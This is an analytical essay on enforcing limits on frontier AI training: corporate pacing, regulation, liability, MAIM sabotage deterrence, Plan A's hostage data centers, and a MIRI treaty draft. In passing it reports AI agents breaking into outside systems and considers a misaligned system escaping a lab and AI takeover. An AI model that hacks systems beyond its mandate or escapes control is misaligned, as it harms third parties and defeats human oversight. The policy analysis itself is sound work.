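Anthropic hopes that good behavior will spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low to make that trade-off worthwhile.

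In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public at the time. A leading company that calls for a slowdown may be sincere and still benefit if every company keeps its current position.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord leaves enforcement to the companies. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months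 before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside evaluators would make such warnings harder to ignore. Anthropic had already committed to giving evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and by November it had begun working with them. But evaluators who depend on a company's permission for access can only report a dangerous training run, not stop it.

Companies also cannot easily agree to slow down, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Saunders (2026) notes in *AIPolitics 29* that Congress already had an antitrust bill of the kind the companies had asked for, but that the House was about to vote instead on who should pay for data centers' power connections.

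### Home governments

A home government that wants to limit domestic AI development is by far the best-placed enforcer. It can send officers into a data center without starting a war, and defenses against foreign attack do not stop it, because its police and courts already operate inside the defended territory.

Amodei's November essay proposes that the United States use this power. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

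The wait would matter most if progress became very fast. Suppose each new model is twice as capable as the last and takes 3.6 months to build, which would match METR's current pace. A 90-day wait would increase the time between models to about 6.6 months. If AI systems doing AI research cut the building time to one month, the wait would increase the time between models from one month to four, and capability would grow 8-fold in a year instead of about 4,000-fold. The benefit would shrink if developers kept improving their methods during the wait, or divided a large advance into steps too small to trigger it. The rule would also bind only the countries that adopted it.

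When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told him to go ahead and slow down, since his company was at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In October Sacks criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller companies. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", or rules that a company shapes to its own advantage.

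His point about the threshold is partly valid. Running at half their full speed, about 2,300 H100s could perform 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in 100 days. At the MIRI draft's price, they would cost about $72 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Congress could spare small companies by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper. But the danger to a hospital or power grid depends on what a model can do, not on whether its developer is one of the leaders, and a rising threshold could exempt models that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier. The MIRI draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Sacks objects even to oversight.

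The whole plan is harder to describe as regulatory capture. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the law. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies from liability if they comply.

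American politicians had shown little interest in limits by the fall. Saunders reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that AI companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the industry's warnings met political intransigence in Washington. In July, a bipartisan House bill proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic.

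The European Union has more formal power. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems.

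But both companies are American, so the Commission cannot send police into the data centers where they train most of their models. It can mainly put pressure on them by restricting their access to European customers, but a developer that keeps a model for its own research isn't selling it in Europe. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also think the Act's research exemption covers internal testing. The Act is therefore better suited to controlling what companies sell than to stopping a training run in another territory.

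Courts can make developers pay for harm. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The threat of such suits gives companies a reason to be careful, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a training program has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But if the company is worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September, its owners face an expected loss of only $14 billion. A bad enough catastrophe would also prevent courts from hearing the case. Liability therefore deters ordinary carelessness much better than it deters a small chance of catastrophe.

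### Why armed forces escape the rules

Governments usually exempt their own armed forces from rules like these. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Buterin designed his all-or-nothing chip switch with such exemptions in mind.

Governments have several reasons to exempt their own military projects from safety rules. Enforcing a rule on a company protects citizens and doesn't require the government to give anything up, but applying the same rule to the army might leave the country weaker than a rival whose army ignores it. Military projects are also secret, so an inspector would need access to information that the government keeps from most of its own officials. Finally, a regulator can revoke the license of a company that breaks the rules, but it answers to the same leaders who ordered the military project, and they are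 unlikely to close a weapons program because an agency objects.

The military exemption could cover more computing power than any covert project would have. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents and armed forces openly controlled a tenth of them, they would have 20 million, compared with about 15 million for a leading company before the deal in the Plan A scenario. A government could also move a company's most dangerous research into a military program without formally changing the civilian limits. To protect defended territories from each other, a limit therefore has to cover each state's military, which is the part least willing to accept inspectors.

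### Sabotage by rival states

Rival states have a strong motive to stop a military project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this motive, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rival states would want to stop a state from building the only superintelligence, and that they could. With it, that state could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises that it would use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They could act beforehand because frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax,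 and the chip supply is fragile. They might start with minor cyberattacks to show their displeasure and go on to destroy hardware if the project continued.

MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds, much as Israel and the United States have tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. Although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, it does not rely on retaliation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM would be as reliable as nuclear deterrence, since a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat works even if nobody can identify the attacker, because the project fails either way.

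Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage may give a state no reason to stop its project, because it loses the project either way. Let B be the value of winning the race, q the chance that rivals sabotage the project in time, and k any extra damage they do. Racing is worth (1 − q)B − qk, and giving up is worth zero. If B is 100, q is 0.9 and k is zero, racing is worth 10, so the state races even though it will probably fail.

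Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals should aim their threats at especially dangerous methods. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A state could then continue unharmed with safer methods. If that slower path is worth 15 in the example, the state prefers it to a race worth 10. This answers the objection as long as the state believes its rivals will leave it alone if it takes the slower path. It also means MAIM works better for steering AI development than for ending it.

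Other critics worry about mistakes. Rehman and colleagues fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that an AI breakthrough could surprise a rival that cannot see into the project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race itself, and say MAIM would reduce them through inspections, agreed warning steps and regular talks. They are right that states might attack each other's data centers even without a doctrine, but one that treats sabotage as legitimate could make leaders quicker to order it.

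David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that transparency would let states set an earlier limit if those projections proved wrong. They also argue that the limits need not be precise, noting that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke nuclear retaliation. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have refrained for other reasons. An attack on the grid is also easy to recognize, whereas a shift from AI-assisted research to fully autonomous research could happen gradually inside a building.

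Hardening data centers would undermine all of this, because MAIM depends on their staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They also expect hardening to be slow and expensive enough to make a project less competitive. But a defended territory would already have secure software, protected power supplies and strong air defenses for other reasons, so extending them to its data centers would cost much less. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten sabotage, and doubt that such a world would stay stable if AI projects became harder to see or sabotage.

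### Plan A's exposed data centers

Plan A tries to solve this problem by changing where data centers are built. It has no world regulator. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the chips would go to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors could inspect both the chips and the monitoring equipment. The United States would put new data centers in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that a rival could destroy the data centers there without bloodshed or setting off a world war.

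The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending messages to the American chips and destroy the data centers in Mongolia. The United States could do the same to China's chips and data centers. Each country could then defend its own people and cities as well as it liked, because the threatened computers would be on foreign soil. This proposal comes closest of all to letting countries defend themselves while keeping the limits enforceable.

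Davidson writes in an essay for Forethought that enforcement would first require the victim to detect the violation. If that takes several days, a fast intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it is only half finished, the violator could copy the AI and its methods to another site before the bombing starts, and then have a decisive head start when both sides rebuild.

The victim must then destroy the data centers quickly. A violator with a powerful new AI might disrupt the attack and fly in troops to defend the sites, and it could have disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism beforehand. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centers. Enforcement is harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within China's reach and some within America's. The United States could no longer destroy all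 of Europe's computing power by itself, so it would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break the deal together.

Davidson worries most about whether the victim would choose to act. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other would also discourage enforcement, because a country that destroys its rival's data centers expects to lose its own. To keep the violator from soon rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which might make up most of the physical economy by the 2030s.

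Destruction could even leave the victim further behind. Plan A lets each country keep some chips in storage, beyond the reach of the threat, in the proportions that existed before the deal. Davidson gives these shares of the world's computing power:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2040, under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| In storage, after everything else is destroyed | 80% | 8% | 12% |

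Destroying both sides' data centers would take China from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. So if the United States broke the deal, a Chinese leader who cared mainly about winning would do better to race with the chips China had than to destroy the data centers.

A leader who fears a misaligned superintelligence might still carry out the threat to bomb most of the economy. Suppose the leader considers that loss a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI. Bombing is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than 10 percentage points. A president who takes office years after the deal might expect a reduction of only 5 points, or take a week to decide. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against bombing most of the economy would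 be far greater.

He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the attack automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also give control of weapons to the technology that the deal is meant to restrict. If such a system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of destroying much of the world's economy by mistake would be almost 10 percent over a decade.

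Davidson also thinks Plan A would help China catch up in chips and methods, so China might come to dominate the world if the deal collapsed. He expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination, but American leaders may weigh the two risks differently. Their reluctance to give up a lead is another reason they might never sign.

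### A treaty and its powers

A treaty could replace some of these improvised threats with agreed procedures. The MIRI draft would create an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China. Any member country that suspected another could demand an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

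The council could also order up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left it.

This procedure has a serious weakness, because the council can order an inspection only by consensus. The United States could block an inspection of an American site, and China could block one of a Chinese site. The host must also approve the inspectors. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run their own verification with their intelligence agencies, giving them everything the treaty's technical staff learns, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Each country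 would probably learn of a large violation by the other, but it might not be able to prove it to anyone else.

If other measures fail, the draft allows what it calls Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy the hardware by force. This applies to countries outside the treaty as well. The draft tries to keep such attacks limited:

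- Outside emergencies, trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first.
- The attacker publicly names its targets and says what would end the operation.
- It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.
- The other members agree not to retaliate, and the council later reviews whether the attack was justified.

A country outside the treaty has made no promise not to retaliate. The draft cites the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked many Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. These cases show that strong states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous program in a weaker one. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so the cases are poor evidence that anyone would bomb a data center in the United States or China. Against a well-defended nuclear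 power, the clause mainly provides a legal justification for an attack that the country's neighbors might be afraid to carry out.

The Security Council has the same limitation. It can authorize sanctions or force against any country, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, could therefore block any such action against themselves or an ally.

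The treaty could be very effective outside the United States and China. The MIRI researchers believe that a determined coalition led by those two countries could bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they estimate that the next country would take a couple of years to catch up, so the coalition would have some time to act. But smaller countries would have to accept that two foreign powers could enter or destroy their data centers, while each of those powers could block inspections of its own.

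Actual diplomacy is far from any of this. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American one uses the term "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about systems that surpass humans. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

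Neither statement sets a limit on training or provides for inspections. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs. It notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control. An incident channel could help the two countries survive an accident, though it would not stop them from training the system that caused it. If a misaligned system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation might keep China from treating the attack as an act of war.

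The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can inspect a data center or punish a violation.

### A single dominant power

A state or coalition far stronger than all others could enforce the limits without anyone's consent and without waiting for rivals to decide whether to sacrifice their own economies. It could inspect every data center, cut off chips and destroy a forbidden project without fear of retaliation. Security would no longer stand in the way of enforcement, because no other territory could defend itself against the dominant power.

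Barnett and Scher examine one way this might happen, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because a single project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. But they rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high.

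They list seven things the project would have to do: keep its lead, prevent dangerous AI from spreading, avoid war, overcome limits in hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and keep anyone from seizing power inside the government. If it had an 80 percent chance of managing each, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 21 percent chance of managing all seven. The 80 percent figure is invented and the chances are surely related, but a plan with this many ways to fail needs very high odds at every step.

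Buterin proposed decentralized defense largely to avoid putting this much power in one place. The MIRI researchers make the related argument that between one and ten people might control a superintelligence in private hands.

A dominant power could limit everyone's AI development except its own. To become dominant through AI, it would first have to win the race that the limits were meant to prevent, taking the same risk of building a misaligned system as any other developer. If it then decided to train something still more powerful, nobody outside would be strong enough to stop it.
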